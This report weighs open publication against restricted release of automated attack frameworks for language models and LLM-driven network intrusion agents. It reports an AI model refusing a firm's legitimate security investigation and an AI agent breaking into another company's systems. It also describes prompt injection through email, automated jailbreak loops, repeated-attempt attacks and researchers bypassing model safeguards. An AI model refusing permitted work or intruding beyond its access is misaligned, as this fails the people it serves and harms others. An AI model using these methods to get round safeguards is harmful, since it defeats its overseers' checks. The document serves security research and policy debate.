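# Publishing Automated Attack Frameworks for Language Models: Misuse Risk and Built-in Safeguards

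## What attack frameworks are and why their publication is disputed

An attack framework is reusable software that automatically generates attacks on a computer system, runs them and scores the results. Some frameworks attack large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, or the applications that companies build on them. Others use language models to attack ordinary computer networks. Companies and researchers publish much of this software for free so that defenders can find weaknesses before criminals do, but criminals can run the same code. Software that can be used for both protection and harm is usually called dual-use.

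Attack frameworks automate red teaming, which is attacking a system with its owner's consent to find and fix faults. The term comes from warfare and reached AI through computer security (Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues, 2024, *garak*). Microsoft set up its AI Red Team in 2018, and by October 2024 the team had tested more than 100 products (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025, *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*). Red teaming and a real attack can use identical technical steps. They differ in whether the owner consents and what happens to the findings, neither of which can be seen in the code.

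### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

Developers train language models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with fraud or weapons. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply with such a request anyway. The person who enters it is usually trying to get around the refusal.

Prompt injection exploits a different weakness. A language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, and it often fails to keep the two apart. Bullwinkel and colleagues give the example of an assistant that summarises a user's email. A scammer emails the user a hidden instruction to output a malicious link. When the assistant reads the message to summarise it, it follows the instruction and shows the link to the user, who has no reason to be suspicious.

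The damage an attack can do depends on what the model can access. *An introduction to automated LLM red teaming*, a tutorial from the security firm NVISO, describes a deliberately weak chatbot that could fetch company documents and send email. The program gave the model each user's permissions and relied on it to enforce them. In some tests, a user without the right permissions could obtain a confidential (in this case fictitious) document by making a plausible request, without breaking any conventional software.

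### How a model-testing framework works

A model-testing framework is an attack framework whose target is a language model or an application built on one. One argument for automating this testing is that language models are partly random, so a model may refuse an input and then comply with the same input a minute later. A human tester therefore has to try each idea many times, across many kinds of harm. When Microsoft released its framework PyRIT in February 2024, it described an exercise in which the team generated several thousand malicious prompts and scored the answers in hours instead of weeks.

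Most attack frameworks run some version of the same loop. An attacking component proposes an input, either drawn from a stored collection or written by a separate language model. The framework sends the input to the target and records the answer. A judge then marks the answer as a success or failure, or grades it. The attacking component uses the score to revise the input and tries again. In their survey *Building Safe GenAI Applications*, Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) find this cycle in several of the best-known automated attack methods. Some tests skip the revision and work through a fixed list of inputs. This takes fewer resources, but Derczynski and colleagues concede that a fixed plan makes an audit brittle and covers only a small part of what a user might type.

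The judge is the weakest part of the loop. The simplest judges look for stock phrases of refusal and count any answer without them as a success. Others are classifiers trained on examples of harmful text, and many recent ones are language models that apply written criteria. These judges can disagree widely. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight attack methods on three small open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download and run), using the same 50 harmful requests each time. An attack based on translation succeeded in 96.0% of cases according to the phrase-matching judge, but in 2.7% according to a language model that checked whether the answer was specific and convincing. The gap arose partly because some answers neither refused nor helped. The researchers read the 50 final answers from one of the models and found that 31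 merely translated the request back into English.

### Attack success rate and the effect of repetition

The standard measure of an attack is its attack success rate, the fraction of harmful requests on which the judge counts it as successful. If a tester tries 50 harmful requests and the judge finds a harmful answer to 10, the rate is 20%. Many studies allow several attempts at each request and count the request as a success if any attempt works, so allowing more attempts can greatly raise the rate.

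Suppose a model gives way to a certain request once in a hundred tries, so that the chance of success on one attempt is p = 0.01. The chance that a single attempt fails is 0.99, the chance that K attempts all fail is 0.99 multiplied by itself K times, and so

chance of at least one success in K attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^K.

With p = 0.01, the chance of at least one success is about 10% for 10 attempts, 60% for 90, 95% for 300 and over 99% for 500, even though each attempt has the same 1% chance of succeeding. A person might give up after ten refusals, but a script can send 500 requests unattended, and an attacker generally needs only one success.

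The calculation assumes that attempts are independent and that each has a 1% chance of success. Real attempts depart from these assumptions. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) argues that a repeated-attempt figure is meaningful only if the attempts are genuinely different. If the tester sends identical text to a model that always gives the same reply, 500 attempts amount to one. Requests also vary in difficulty, so *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) treats the chance of success as varying from case to case. The effect of this variation can be large. If half the requests have a 2% chance of success per attempt and the other half have none, the average is still 1%, but after 300 attempts at each request the overall success rate is near 50%, not 95%, and further attempts will barely raise it.

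On recent models, attackers seem to benefit only briefly from using feedback from one attempt to improve the next. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports that 247 of one iterative method's 477 successes against Claude Fable 5 came at the first step, and that the yield had fallen sharply by the third.

Even so, repeating a request can be enough to get a harmful answer. Nguyen and colleagues put their 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, an open-weight model from 2023, in plain words, without a jailbreak. When they made each request once, neither the phrase-matching judge nor the stricter language-model judge detected a success. When they made each request 100 times, the stricter judge detected at least one harmful answer for half of the requests. (The phrase-matching judge's figure was 100%, but some of those answers were incoherent or off topic.) The true figure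 may be lower than half, because a fallible judge has 100 chances per request to mark a harmless answer as harmful. Because Llama 2 is small and old, the result is stronger evidence that a single refusal proves little than of how today's leading models behave.

Both sides of the publication dispute quote attack success rates. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, liken the common practice of comparing these rates to a medical trial that sets three-year survival under one treatment against two-year survival under another. They argue that two success rates are comparable only if they estimate the same kind of quantity and the judge measures what it is supposed to measure. A headline that a published tool "breaks" a model 90% of the time is hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts it took and who decided what counted as a success.

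### garak, PyRIT and promptfoo

The main examples are three free model-testing frameworks. The table's star counts (bookmarks by users of the code-hosting site GitHub) come from Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026). The contributor counts come from Trendshift's *NVIDIA/garak*, AppSec Santa and Ecosyste.ms, which collected them at different times in 2026 and may use different counting methods.

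| Tool | Maintainer | Licence | GitHub stars, 9 November 2026 | Contributors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| garak | NVIDIA and community | Apache 2.0 | 9,967 | 99 |
| PyRIT | Microsoft AI Red Team and community | MIT | 4,777 | 117 |
| promptfoo | Promptfoo team, now part of OpenAI | MIT | 26,998 | 298, including bots |

garak is a scanner. Its user names a target, and the program fires a large stock of tests at it and writes a report of what got through. Its designers modelled it on Nmap, a long-established program that sends packets to the machines on a network and analyses what comes back. PyRIT is closer to a workshop for professional testers, who assemble their own attacks from its parts, including conversations that develop over many turns. Bullwinkel and colleagues are frank about its dual use: PyRIT can jailbreak a target automatically with the help of an "uncensored" version of a powerful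 model, meaning one without the usual refusals.

promptfoo is mainly for developers who want to test an application every time they change it. On 9 March 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would acquire the company behind it and build the technology into Frontier, its platform for AI agents in business, while continuing the open-source project. The most popular of the three tools thus belongs to a company whose own models are among its obvious targets.

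In *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, founders Webster and D'Angelo reported that more than 350,000 developers used the tool, 130,000 of them each month, as did teams at over a quarter of the Fortune 500. Ecosyste.ms, which tracks open-source projects, recorded 415,776 downloads in one month around the start of June 2026. This overstates the number of people using it, because automated build systems download the same package repeatedly. More importantly for this report, none of these figures separates defenders from attackers.

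### What an open architecture means in practice

All three tools have an open architecture, in which a core program runs the loop and the attacks, targets and judges plug in as separate modules. Before garak, a tester who wanted to try an attack from an academic paper had to hope that the researchers had released their code, and then rework it for a different model. Derczynski and colleagues wanted to end this, and to let non-experts test a model quickly. They compare adding an attack to garak, which takes one Python module, to adding an exploit to Metasploit, the standard open-source collection of attacks on conventional software. The documentation for Microsoft's *PyRIT* similarly describes each part of the tool as a "Lego-brick of functionality", and the project page invites contributions from people who are neither Microsoft employees nor experienced red teamers.

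Once the maintainers accept a module, every user receives it with the next update. The project page, NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*, lists more than 190 tests, or "probes". By default, the program runs all the active probes against the target the user names and asks for five answers to each prompt, so a user can run an attack without knowing it exists. New versions come often. Agent Security Index found garak at version 0.17.1 and PyRIT at 1.1.0 on 9 November 2026; by 5 December they had reached 0.18.0 and 1.2.1.

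Anyone can propose changes, but maintainers decide what enters the official version. Promptfoo's maintainers had merged 2,937 of 4,040 proposed changes by June 2026, and two accounts made most of the project's recorded changes (5,482 of 8,907). Maintainers control only the official version, however. The MIT and Apache licences let anyone make a fork, an independent copy that its holder can change and redistribute, and they set no conditions on what the code is used for. A module that the maintainers reject can therefore remain available in a fork. Derczynski and colleagues ask in their paper's ethics section for use only against systems whose owner has agreed, but the Apache licence does not require this.

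Attack frameworks appeal to defenders because a small company without AI specialists can use one to test its chatbot against attacks that took researchers months to devise. garak's stated aim is to "lift the LLM security poverty line". An unskilled attacker can also use these frameworks to run the attacks without spending months devising them.

### Frameworks that attack networks

In an agentic offensive framework, by contrast, language models plan and carry out intrusions into computer networks. They look for exposed machines, choose a weakness, try to exploit it and use the result to decide what to do next. ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI are examples. Defenders have a legitimate use for these systems in penetration testing, the long-standing practice of hiring someone to break into one's own network. Research on them is growing quickly. *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team* (2026) cites, among other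 works, an autonomous system for red teaming networks of several machines and a comparison of AI agents with human professionals in real penetration tests.

Model-testing frameworks and agentic offensive frameworks raise the same question about publication because both turn attack skill into code that is easy to copy, and the author cannot see who runs it. Security professionals had already debated this question about conventional offensive tools in 2019 and 2020. The two kinds of framework can also be used together, since an intruder whose framework runs on a commercial model may need a jailbreak to keep the model from refusing requests.

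Most of the recorded misuse, however, involves agentic offensive frameworks, which differ from garak and PyRIT in the harm they can do and in how defenders can respond. A successful jailbreak yields text that a model should have withheld, while a successful intrusion gives the attacker access to someone else's computer. The developer of a hosted model can watch for attacks, close accounts and correct the model once for all its users, but a weakness in common network equipment stays open until thousands of separate owners have each repaired their own. A criminal campaign run with an agentic framework is therefore little evidence about whether publishing a jailbreak scanner does harm. Similarly, a scanner's usefulness to developers is not a strong reason to publish a tool that breaks into networks.

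Some people think the makers of attack frameworks should publish the code openly. Others think they should withhold it or restrict access, for instance through gated release, which gives the code to applicants only after checking their identity and purpose. A third group favours publishing it with built-in limits, which are features of the tool or its licence meant to prevent misuse. The three groups disagree on four points: how much published frameworks help attackers and how much they help defenders, whether anyone can withdraw a framework after publication, whether built-in limits and kill switches (means of stopping a running tool or disabling distributed copies) prevent misuse, and whether conferences, code hosts and the law restrain release.

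## The case for open publication

People who publish attack frameworks openly rarely claim that the code is harmless. Derczynski and colleagues accept that garak may help malicious users at first, but they expect language models to end up safer because finding and reporting weaknesses tends to improve security. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) describe a model they trained to write attacks for any goal that a user describes in ordinary language. They also acknowledge the dual-use risk but believe that access to red-teaming tools helps developers "on balance".

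People who publish attack frameworks give five reasons to expect a net benefit. They argue that attackers already have such tools, and that defenders with little money can only use free ones. They also argue that other researchers need the code to check results, that a shared framework lets researchers compare defences, and that outsiders find faults that one team misses. Each reason depends on an assumption that is truer of some tools than of others.

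### Attackers already have such tools

The researchers behind hackingBuddyGPT make this argument most plainly. They built the agentic offensive framework at TU Wien, a technical university in Vienna, to turn an ordinary Linux account into an administrator's. According to TU Wien Informatics' *HackingBuddyGPT goes GitHub Accelerator 2024* (2024), Andreas Happe, Jürgen Cito and several master's students run the project and hope to make the world safer by helping security professionals "get more hacking done".

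hackingBuddyGPT's *Ethics* page states that criminals already use language models, so "we cannot contain their threat anymore", while defenders can only gain from learning what the models can and cannot do. The project therefore releases its benchmarks, prototypes and run logs. Defenders can study the logs to learn how an attack by a language model differs from one by a person.

Jailbreaks are often already circulating among attackers before a framework includes them. *LLM Security*, a set of tutorial slides on garak and similar tools, describes the usual path of a new attack, which starts in small Discord groups and private chats, reaches social media within about a week, and appears in an academic paper 30 to 90 days after discovery. By the time someone adds the attack to a framework, attentive attackers may have had it for months.

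The argument that attackers already have a capability gives no reason to supply it to inattentive attackers, who will not have had it. Publication should be judged by its marginal risk, the harm it adds beyond what attackers could already do, which differs from one attacker to the next. Some supporters of openness accept this. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse. A week later, researchers at the security company Endgame, now part of Elastic, responded in Elastic's *Why we release our security research*. They noted that states had the resources to rebuild GPT-2, but thought that "every script kiddie" (an unskilled attacker who runs other people's code) should probably not have it. *Incalmo* (2025), which presents an open-source system for attacking networks of several machines, also acknowledges that such tools can make attacks easier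 for bad actors.

Using a language model in an attack is also different from having a framework that breaks into networks unattended. Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026), in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, reviewed abuse reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google published in 2024 and 2025. In those reports, attackers mostly used the models to gather information, write and debug malware, and produce phishing messages.

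The best reply is that unskilled attackers no longer need anyone to publish a framework, because a language model can write one for them. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng et al., 2026) used a team of AI agents to turn 30 published jailbreaks into working code, which took 28 minutes per attack on average. If attackers can do the same, withholding a jailbreak paper's code delays them very little. This supports releasing code once the paper is out, but it is equally a reason not to publish the method. The argument is also weaker for agentic offensive frameworks, because a system that breaks into networks takes more work to rebuild than the prompt template or short program behind many jailbreaks.

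The hackingBuddyGPT page also offers the reassurance that models people could run on their own computers, without ethical filters, were not yet good enough at this kind of attack. The hosted models that seemed capable were expensive and had filters, although the researchers admit that users can bypass them. Happe and colleagues now consider this sort of reassurance weaker. A published agentic framework becomes more dangerous whenever its user plugs in a better model, even if its author does no further work. Cochise, a later prototype by Happe and Cito, succeeded 16 to 25 times as often with the generation of models that appeared from about November 2025.

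### Defenders with small budgets

*Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026), a review of automated penetration testing, reports that many small and medium-sized organisations are short of resources for security testing while attackers keep improving. Happe and Cito (2026) give the example of "assumed breach" exercises in *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?*, a replication report on Cochise. In these exercises, testers start inside an organisation's network, on the assumption that some attacker will eventually get in, and see how far they can go. The exercises are expensive, so organisations do not run them regularly, and small firms and charities often cannot afford human testers at all.

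The reason researchers give most often is that these systems ease the shortage of testers or widen access to security. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2025, revised 2026) surveyed 54 papers that introduce autonomous penetration-testing systems. It found that 39 cited at least one of these benefits, while only eight cited preparing defenders for attacks.

The argument shows that cheap testing would be valuable, but not that the code has to be public. A company or public body could run the tests as a low-cost service, or give the code free of charge to organisations it has checked. Amazon has sold automated penetration testing on demand since March 2026. Even with free code, someone has to pay for the language model, interpret the results and fix any problems found. Derczynski and colleagues intend garak to be part of an assessment by people, and warn that it cannot give a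 comprehensive answer about a model's security.

Supporters of openness reply that gatekeepers turn away legitimate users. Happe and colleagues describe a case from July 2026, when an OpenAI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face wanted to investigate with Anthropic's model Opus, but Opus refused because of its cybersecurity safeguards, so the company used an open-weight model instead. This case involved access to a model rather than a framework, but whoever screens applicants for a framework could make the same mistake. A charity with one part-time technician would probably find it harder than Hugging Face to prove its credentials.

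### Reproducing and correcting results

Elastic points out that researchers across machine learning can easily publish a result that depends on a lucky run or favourably chosen examples, and sees open release as a remedy. Happe and Cito followed the same principle in the original Cochise paper, *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* (2025), by releasing the prototype, all the raw logs and their intermediate analysis. They add that "open security tooling ultimately enhances collective cybersecurity."

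Their release also shows that the parts of a release can be published separately. Because the test network needs a powerful computer and is complicated to install, the replication package includes logs that let others redo the analysis without running Cochise. The researchers could have published those logs alone. *FORGE* (2026), which presents an attack that misleads AI research assistants by planting documents for them to find, comes closer to such a limited release. It describes the method in enough detail for others to audit the result and compare defences, and it reports a defence of its own. Its researchers withhold the optimised documents and the scripts that automate the attack.

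A critic can use logs to check whether the researchers counted and interpreted their recorded runs correctly, but somebody has to run the tool to find out whether it would do as well against another network or a newer model.

The experiment by Fang and colleagues is the best available evidence on whether a critic could rebuild an attack from its paper, and it is mixed. Their agents had the original researchers' code for 22 of the 30 jailbreaks and only the text of the paper for the other eight. Across all 30, the rebuilt attacks had success rates that averaged within 0.3 percentage points of the published ones, but overshoots and undershoots cancel out in that average. The average gap in either direction was 5.7 points, and individual results ranged from 16 points below the published figure to 20 above it. A critic whose rebuilt attack falls 16 points short cannot tell whether the original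 result was wrong or the copy was faulty. The original code would help settle this, which is a good reason to share it with other researchers, though not necessarily with everyone.

### HarmBench and the comparison of defences

In early 2024, almost every research group tested jailbreaks in its own way. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) counted at least nine different evaluation set-ups in earlier work. It also found that changing the maximum length of the target model's answer, a setting that had been neglected, could shift the measured success rate by up to 30%. Comparisons between papers were therefore close to meaningless. HarmBench fixed the settings, supplied 510 harmful requests and a common judge, and ran 18 attack methods against 33 models and defences. Every model was vulnerable to at least one attack, though none of the attacks worked well on all the models.

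Mazeika and colleagues also argued that researchers should develop attacks and defences together. Earlier researchers had trained models against a fixed list of attacks, but this team trained a small model to refuse harmful requests while an automated attack kept adapting to it. Afterwards the attack succeeded 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% and 30.2% against two versions of Llama 2, which had been among the most resistant models. The improvement was smaller against attacks that worked differently, so the team suggested training against several different kinds of attack.

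This result gives defenders a reason to want attack code that runs. A written description is enough to understand an attack, but a developer needs working code, preferably for several attacks, to train a model against an adapting attacker. Padmakumar and colleagues want to extend this idea by studying whether attacks from their trained model are useful for teaching other models to resist. That model succeeded in 29% of its attacks on kinds of goals not included in its training, up from 21% before training.

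Several projects have followed HarmBench. JailbreakBench (2024) emphasized runnable attacks and fixed settings, and EasyJailbreak (2024), TeleAI-Safety (2025) and OpenRT (2026) offered interchangeable components. Attacks are still difficult to compare. Fang and colleagues report that engineers usually add new attacks by hand, weeks or months after publication, and that settings vary between papers. Their system runs all 30 rebuilt attacks against ten models with a single judge.

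garak's developers are sceptical of this whole line of argument. Derczynski and colleagues call it "pointless" to treat garak's results as a benchmark, because users configure each run differently and the same failure can matter in one application and not in another. They built the tool to discover problems, not to rank models. garak has since acquired a form of relative scoring, which *LLM Security* describes. The maintainers run the same test on a reference group of recent models and calculate

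Z = (model's score − group's average score) / group's standard deviation.

A Z of 0 is average, and −2 is two standard deviations worse than average. The maintainers repeat the calculation every few months as models change. Z measures how a model compares with its contemporaries, not whether it is safe. If every model does badly on a test, one that fails slightly less often still gets a good score.

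Researchers can also publish a framework without releasing all of it. Mazeika and colleagues published HarmBench's code and data after removing details they thought could help someone do harm. For requests about copyrighted works, they released only cryptographic hashes of the text, which nobody can reverse.

### Contributors from outside

An open project can collect attacks that its own staff would never have thought of. Derczynski and colleagues borrow from military red teaming the idea that a team needs an outside view to challenge its assumptions. The tutorial slides support this idea, stating that individuals tend to find new attacks first and that academic papers often miss what practitioners know. An open framework lets practitioners add their attacks themselves. However, a long list of contributors does not prove that outsiders add much; in promptfoo, for example, two accounts dominate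 the contributions.

The argument also assumes that outsiders who find a fault report it to the people who can fix it. Happe and Cito's survey found nine papers in which researchers bypassed a model's safeguards to make their system work. None of the nine mentioned reporting the bypass to the model's developer. The researchers seem to have treated the bypass as a routine step rather than a finding.

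Even when outsiders report faults, somebody has to read the reports. The maintainers of cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, used to find about 15% of security reports valid. In 2025, as people sent in reports written by language models, the share fell to 5%, and in early 2026 the project stopped paying for reports. The quality then rose so much that cURL's founder, Daniel Stenberg, was spending several hours a day on good reports. Outsiders with automated tools did find real faults, but the maintainers first had to deal with a large number of false reports.

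### When to publish, and what to publish with it

Few advocates of openness want to publish everything at once. *LLM Security* recommends a timetable from conventional computer security. Whoever finds a flaw notifies the developer, waits a fixed time (30 to 90 days is common), and then publishes the details. Conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics, a leading body in language-processing research, have required this since April 2025. The full source code comes later, with a peer-reviewed paper 100 to 400 days or more after the flaw's discovery, by which time the developer should ideally have fixed it.

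Endgame's researchers set themselves a further condition, which was to publish a defence with each attack. One of their releases altered malware until a detector based on machine learning failed to recognise it. They published the best defence they knew alongside it, and they had attacked a lookalike of commercial products, not a copy. Elastic lists four principles drawn from such releases:

- Consult people who have no stake in publication.
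- Notify affected parties early and give them generous time.
- Expect and welcome public criticism.
- Do not assume bad motives in researchers who decide to release or to withhold.

Pairing attacks with defences is still uncommon. Only four of the 54 papers in Happe and Cito's survey recommended defences specific to language models, and another 13 gave general advice such as tightening a system's configuration.

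These conditions work best when an attack exploits a particular weakness. A researcher who finds a jailbreak can notify the model's developer and wait for a fix. An agentic offensive framework looks for whatever weakness a network has, so, as Happe and colleagues point out, its author has no particular company to warn or fix to wait for. Happe and one of those colleagues, Cito, run hackingBuddyGPT, and their position has changed since its ethics page was written. They still think automated testing may eventually give more organisations access to security, but they now judge its short-term effect to favour attackers. They advise researchers who develop attack and defence together to concentrate on the defence and put the attacking components behind access controls.

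## The case for withholding the code or restricting access

Security professionals were already arguing over whether to restrict attack code before language models could use it. In 2019 the dispute was over conventional programs that a person had to operate. Much of today's case for restriction adapts arguments from both sides of that debate.

### The debate of 2019 and 2020

Andrew Thompson started the dispute with a blog post that opposed making offensive tools available to everyone on the internet. Thompson worked for FireEye, a security company whose Mandiant division investigated breaches, and could cite its data on real break-ins. *Adding to the Dialogue*, a defence of Thompson's position, cites the example of APT33, a hacking group linked to Iran that used the free tools Empire, Metasploit and Mimikatz.

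The main argument is that publishing a tool saves attackers the limited time and money they would otherwise spend writing their own, leaving them more for everything else. Richard Bejtlich, a former chief security officer of Mandiant, supported Thompson and added two points. In *Security community tools help intruders*, he explains that a tool helps investigators identify an intruder when only one group uses it, but not when anyone can download it. His second point directly answers the claim that attackers already have such tools. The most skilled groups are few and do not attack everyone, but once a researcher publishes an equivalent of their tools, the least skilled criminals have it too.

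The main reply, *Misconceptions Regarding "Offensive Security Tools"*, disputes Thompson's statement that open release had "no viable justification". Organisations use the tools to find out whether they are vulnerable, and restricting access would handicap the weakest organisations. Well-known tools are also easier to detect, because security companies can study them. The post adds that the reports investigators publish on break-ins also teach criminals what works.

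Mimikatz, which extracts passwords from Windows computers, is the post's best example. Its author published it after someone stole a copy at a conference in Russia, and many defensive products can now counter it. *Should there be restrictions on the release of hacking tools?* (2019), an outline of the arguments on each side, says the tool eventually led to Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects stored passwords. The post's other main example is less convincing. A group called the Shadow Brokers obtained and released attack tools from the US National Security Agency, after which Microsoft's patches let alert organisations protect themselves. The post concedes that large malware attacks reused some of the exploits. The case shows that secret tools can leak, but also that they can do a lot of harm once public.

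*Adding to the Dialogue* considers the strongest objection to be that criminals deprived of public tools would write their own. It accepts that they would, but argues that the expense would leave them worse off. Some defenders prefer attackers to use public tools because defenders can prepare for them. The post replies that most companies can barely manage basic security and will not respond in time. This claim rests on the writer's experience, and the post suggests a survey to test it. Litvak (2020) observed in *Advanced Pasta Threat* that very little evidence supported either view, although more and more attackers were relying on open-source tools.

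In *Utilitarian Nightmare*, the security researcher Adam Caudill looks for a method both sides could use and proposes judging each release by its consequences for everyone affected, whatever the author's motives. The questions include whether an attacker of average skill could exploit the flaw without the tool, whether a patch exists and users have had time to install it, and whether users could tell they were affected without the tool. Caudill had once published the encryption mistakes in a piece of ransomware, which might have helped victims recover their files but also showed the criminals what to fix. Caudill was still unsure whether that had been ethical. The questions are useful, but they don't establish how much weight each answer should carry.

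### What language models change

Patrick Fussell, who heads IBM's adversary simulation team, used to think that the value of sharing among professionals usually outweighed the harm. In IBM's *When offensive security knowledge becomes AI training data* (2026), he explained why he doubts that this will last. Many language models learn from internet text that includes blog posts, code and conference talks about new attack techniques, and they can then help a user carry out those techniques. Six years earlier, a novice had to read a description carefully, build a test lab and work through the failures, which gave defenders time to prepare. Fussell believes that this time is shrinking.

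He offers professional judgement but no measurements. Fang and colleagues' agents rebuilt published jailbreaks quickly, which supports his view for jailbreaks. However, those agents worked directly from the published material, so a technique can be quickly reusable before any developer has trained a model on it.

Fussell's reasoning supports keeping the newest techniques private, not just their code. He expects serious work to move into invitation-only channels while introductory material stays public. One benefit he lists is that important techniques will remain effective for longer. That helps companies such as IBM that sell simulated attacks, but it also means that the systems these techniques work on will remain vulnerable for longer.

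Another argument for restricting access is that a user can point an agentic offensive framework at a new target without rewriting it. A conventional exploit usually targets one flaw and stops working once the owner repairs it. An agentic framework gives a language model a goal and a set of tools, and leaves it to work out the attack. Caudill's questions about patches are therefore hard to apply to an agent. Happe and colleagues compare building such a framework to teaching penetration testing to students.

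A user has to change little to adapt the 2026 version of Cochise, Happe and Cito's framework for attacking company networks, to a new network. The program is 630 lines long, and the user only edits a written description of the task (Happe and Cito, 2026). With another description and an ordinary Linux machine, it could do routine system administration. However, the researchers report results from only one practice network, which they liken to that of a badly maintained small or medium-sized company. Cochise also needs a foothold inside the network before it can start.

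The other argument is that old code becomes more capable when its user plugs in a better model. Cochise connects to models through a standard interface, so users can easily swap one for another. With either Google's Gemini 3 Flash or Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, it took complete control of the practice network in three of five runs. With Gemini, the average cost was 11 US cents per compromised account.

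In a thought experiment, Happe and colleagues imagine a careful researcher who gives an agent the best available safeguards against attacking systems outside its assigned targets. A user later substitutes a model that can get around those safeguards in a way nobody could have foreseen. The researcher's code hasn't changed, and the researcher would be hard to blame, but the combination of code and model is now dangerous. An author can therefore judge whether a framework is safe to publish only for the models that exist at the time.

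Yet Happe and Cito released Cochise, partly because they attribute its offensive capability to the models rather than to their short program. They found the models' improvement "especially concerning", but noted that developers were increasingly controlling who could use the most capable ones. This is a serious objection to withholding frameworks. If a capable model needs only 630 lines of supporting code, an attacker can easily replace that code, and restricting the model does more good. The core code of three comparable systems was 3 to 15 times as long, and in this line of research, simpler programs with better models have gradually replaced complicated ones.

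The objection is weaker for small models. Happe and Cito cite earlier work in which a more elaborate framework helped smaller models attack networks of several machines. Many small models are open-weight, so nobody can restrict access to them after release. Withholding code therefore makes the most sense when a framework lets a small, downloadable model carry out intrusions competently.

When a framework tests other models, better models can strengthen both the attacker and the target. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) compared more than 600 pairs of attacking and target models and found that stronger models were both better attackers and more resistant targets. Attack success depended on the gap in capability between the two. An old jailbreak tool with a new attacking model may therefore gain little against an equally new target, but a neglected company network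 does not become harder to attack when a better model appears.

### Forms of restriction, from mildest to strictest

The mildest restriction is to publish the findings without the code, which Fussell has noticed conference speakers already doing. Readers learn that an attack exists, but an organisation cannot readily test whether it works on its own systems. Fussell expects that security companies that rely on public research to detect attacks would have to invest more in private partnerships. Students lose material to practise on, and according to the 2019 outline of the debate, people from poorer backgrounds also use shared code to build skills and publish their own to show employers what they can do. Language models can rebuild missing code, so withholding it is becoming less harmful to defenders and learners, but also less effective as protection.

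A researcher can also publish the code but hold back the inputs that worked. *RedCodeAgent* (2025) presents a tool for attacking AI agents that write and run code. It releases code and data for research use but restricts access to the full set of successful attack prompts and to the tool's accumulated record of earlier attacks. Other researchers can then inspect the method, but both they and attackers have to pay for many model runs to regenerate the attacks, an expense attackers may find worthwhile. The approach suits model-testing frameworks, whose prompts are easy to separate from the program. It offers much less protection for an agentic offensive framework, in which the model composes new commands for each network.

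Releasing a program without its source code is not a reliable alternative. Happe and colleagues warn that language models can analyse such programs and convert them back into source code.

Gated release is stricter and can work in two ways. One is to give copies only to approved applicants. The makers of Cobalt Strike, a commercial tool for simulating intrusions, verified their buyers and refused some foreign sales. Even so, according to *Misconceptions Regarding "Offensive Security Tools"*, most Cobalt Strike servers on the open internet were running cracked copies. The post gives no count, but the example shows how vetting becomes less effective once a single copy leaks.

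The holder can instead keep the system on its own servers and let approved users operate it remotely, an arrangement often called structured access. Users never receive a copy, and the holder can record what they do and close their accounts. Large model developers already work this way, although Happe and colleagues note that the developers' own abuse reports describe users getting around the controls.

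The most detailed plan for gating is *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), which covers AI models with advanced cyber capabilities and the tools that others build on them. It recommends open access for low-risk systems and progressively tighter control as capability rises. In its example of a middle course, access has three tiers:

| Who | What they can use |
|---|---|
| Makers of operating systems, major software suppliers and security vendors | The full system with minimal safeguards |
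| Smaller security vendors, start-ups and security researchers | A partly restricted system, which can show that a flaw is exploitable but not plan a campaign against a named target |
| Everyone else | Basic access, with safeguards against dual-use capabilities |

Tiered access costs money to run and can delay legitimate users while the holder checks them. It may also need new technical controls that permit one use of a capability and block another. *Asymmetry by Design* acknowledges that badly designed tiers could widen the gap between rich and poor defenders.

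The strictest option is to publish nothing. Two members of the offensive security team at Salesforce, a business software company, planned to release Meatpistol, a tool that cut the time to produce new versions of malicious code from days to seconds. Shortly before they were to present it at the DEF CON hacking conference, an executive told them not to release the code, according to a teaching case from Santa Clara University.

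Total secrecy gives defenders no chance to prepare. *Asymmetry by Design* calls the resulting danger an "offensive overhang", in which a few states or companies race ahead and other organisations are unprepared if someone steals the hidden capability or attacks with it. *FireEye and the red-team tools* describes an example. In December 2020, FireEye, Thompson's employer, disclosed that state-backed intruders had stolen the private tools it used to test clients' defences. The company acted responsibly by quickly publishing signatures for detecting the tools, but outsiders did not have those signatures when the theft happened.

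*Asymmetry by Design* therefore reserves near-total restriction for extreme cases, such as a system that would give a small criminal group the abilities of a state. Happe and colleagues similarly say that researchers should test a model only in isolation, and not publish it openly, if it can sabotage critical infrastructure on its own.

### Who decides, and who gets access

Each form of restriction gives someone the power to decide who gets access. Under open publication, the author decides. At Salesforce, an executive overruled the people who had written the tool. A company that restricts access to a hosted system chooses its users, but a government may overrule the company. Happe and colleagues report that the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give more companies access to Mythos, a model with advanced offensive abilities. *Industry and academia call on administration to free Anthropic's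 AI model* (Kelley, 2026) reports that more than 30 professionals asked the US administration in June 2026 to free an Anthropic model, arguing in part that defenders needed it to patch vulnerabilities in their networks.

*Adding to the Dialogue* defends gatekeeping by comparing security with medicine, where anyone can buy some drugs but others require a prescription. Access to the most dangerous tools could similarly depend on proven skill and ethical conduct. The comparison is weakened by the lack of licensing bodies in offensive security, which the post acknowledges. Without them, the decision usually falls to companies with commercial interests, and to very few countries. Happe and colleagues observe that American and Chinese companies make most of the leading models. They mention an international oversight committee as an alternative, but think the political climate is against it.

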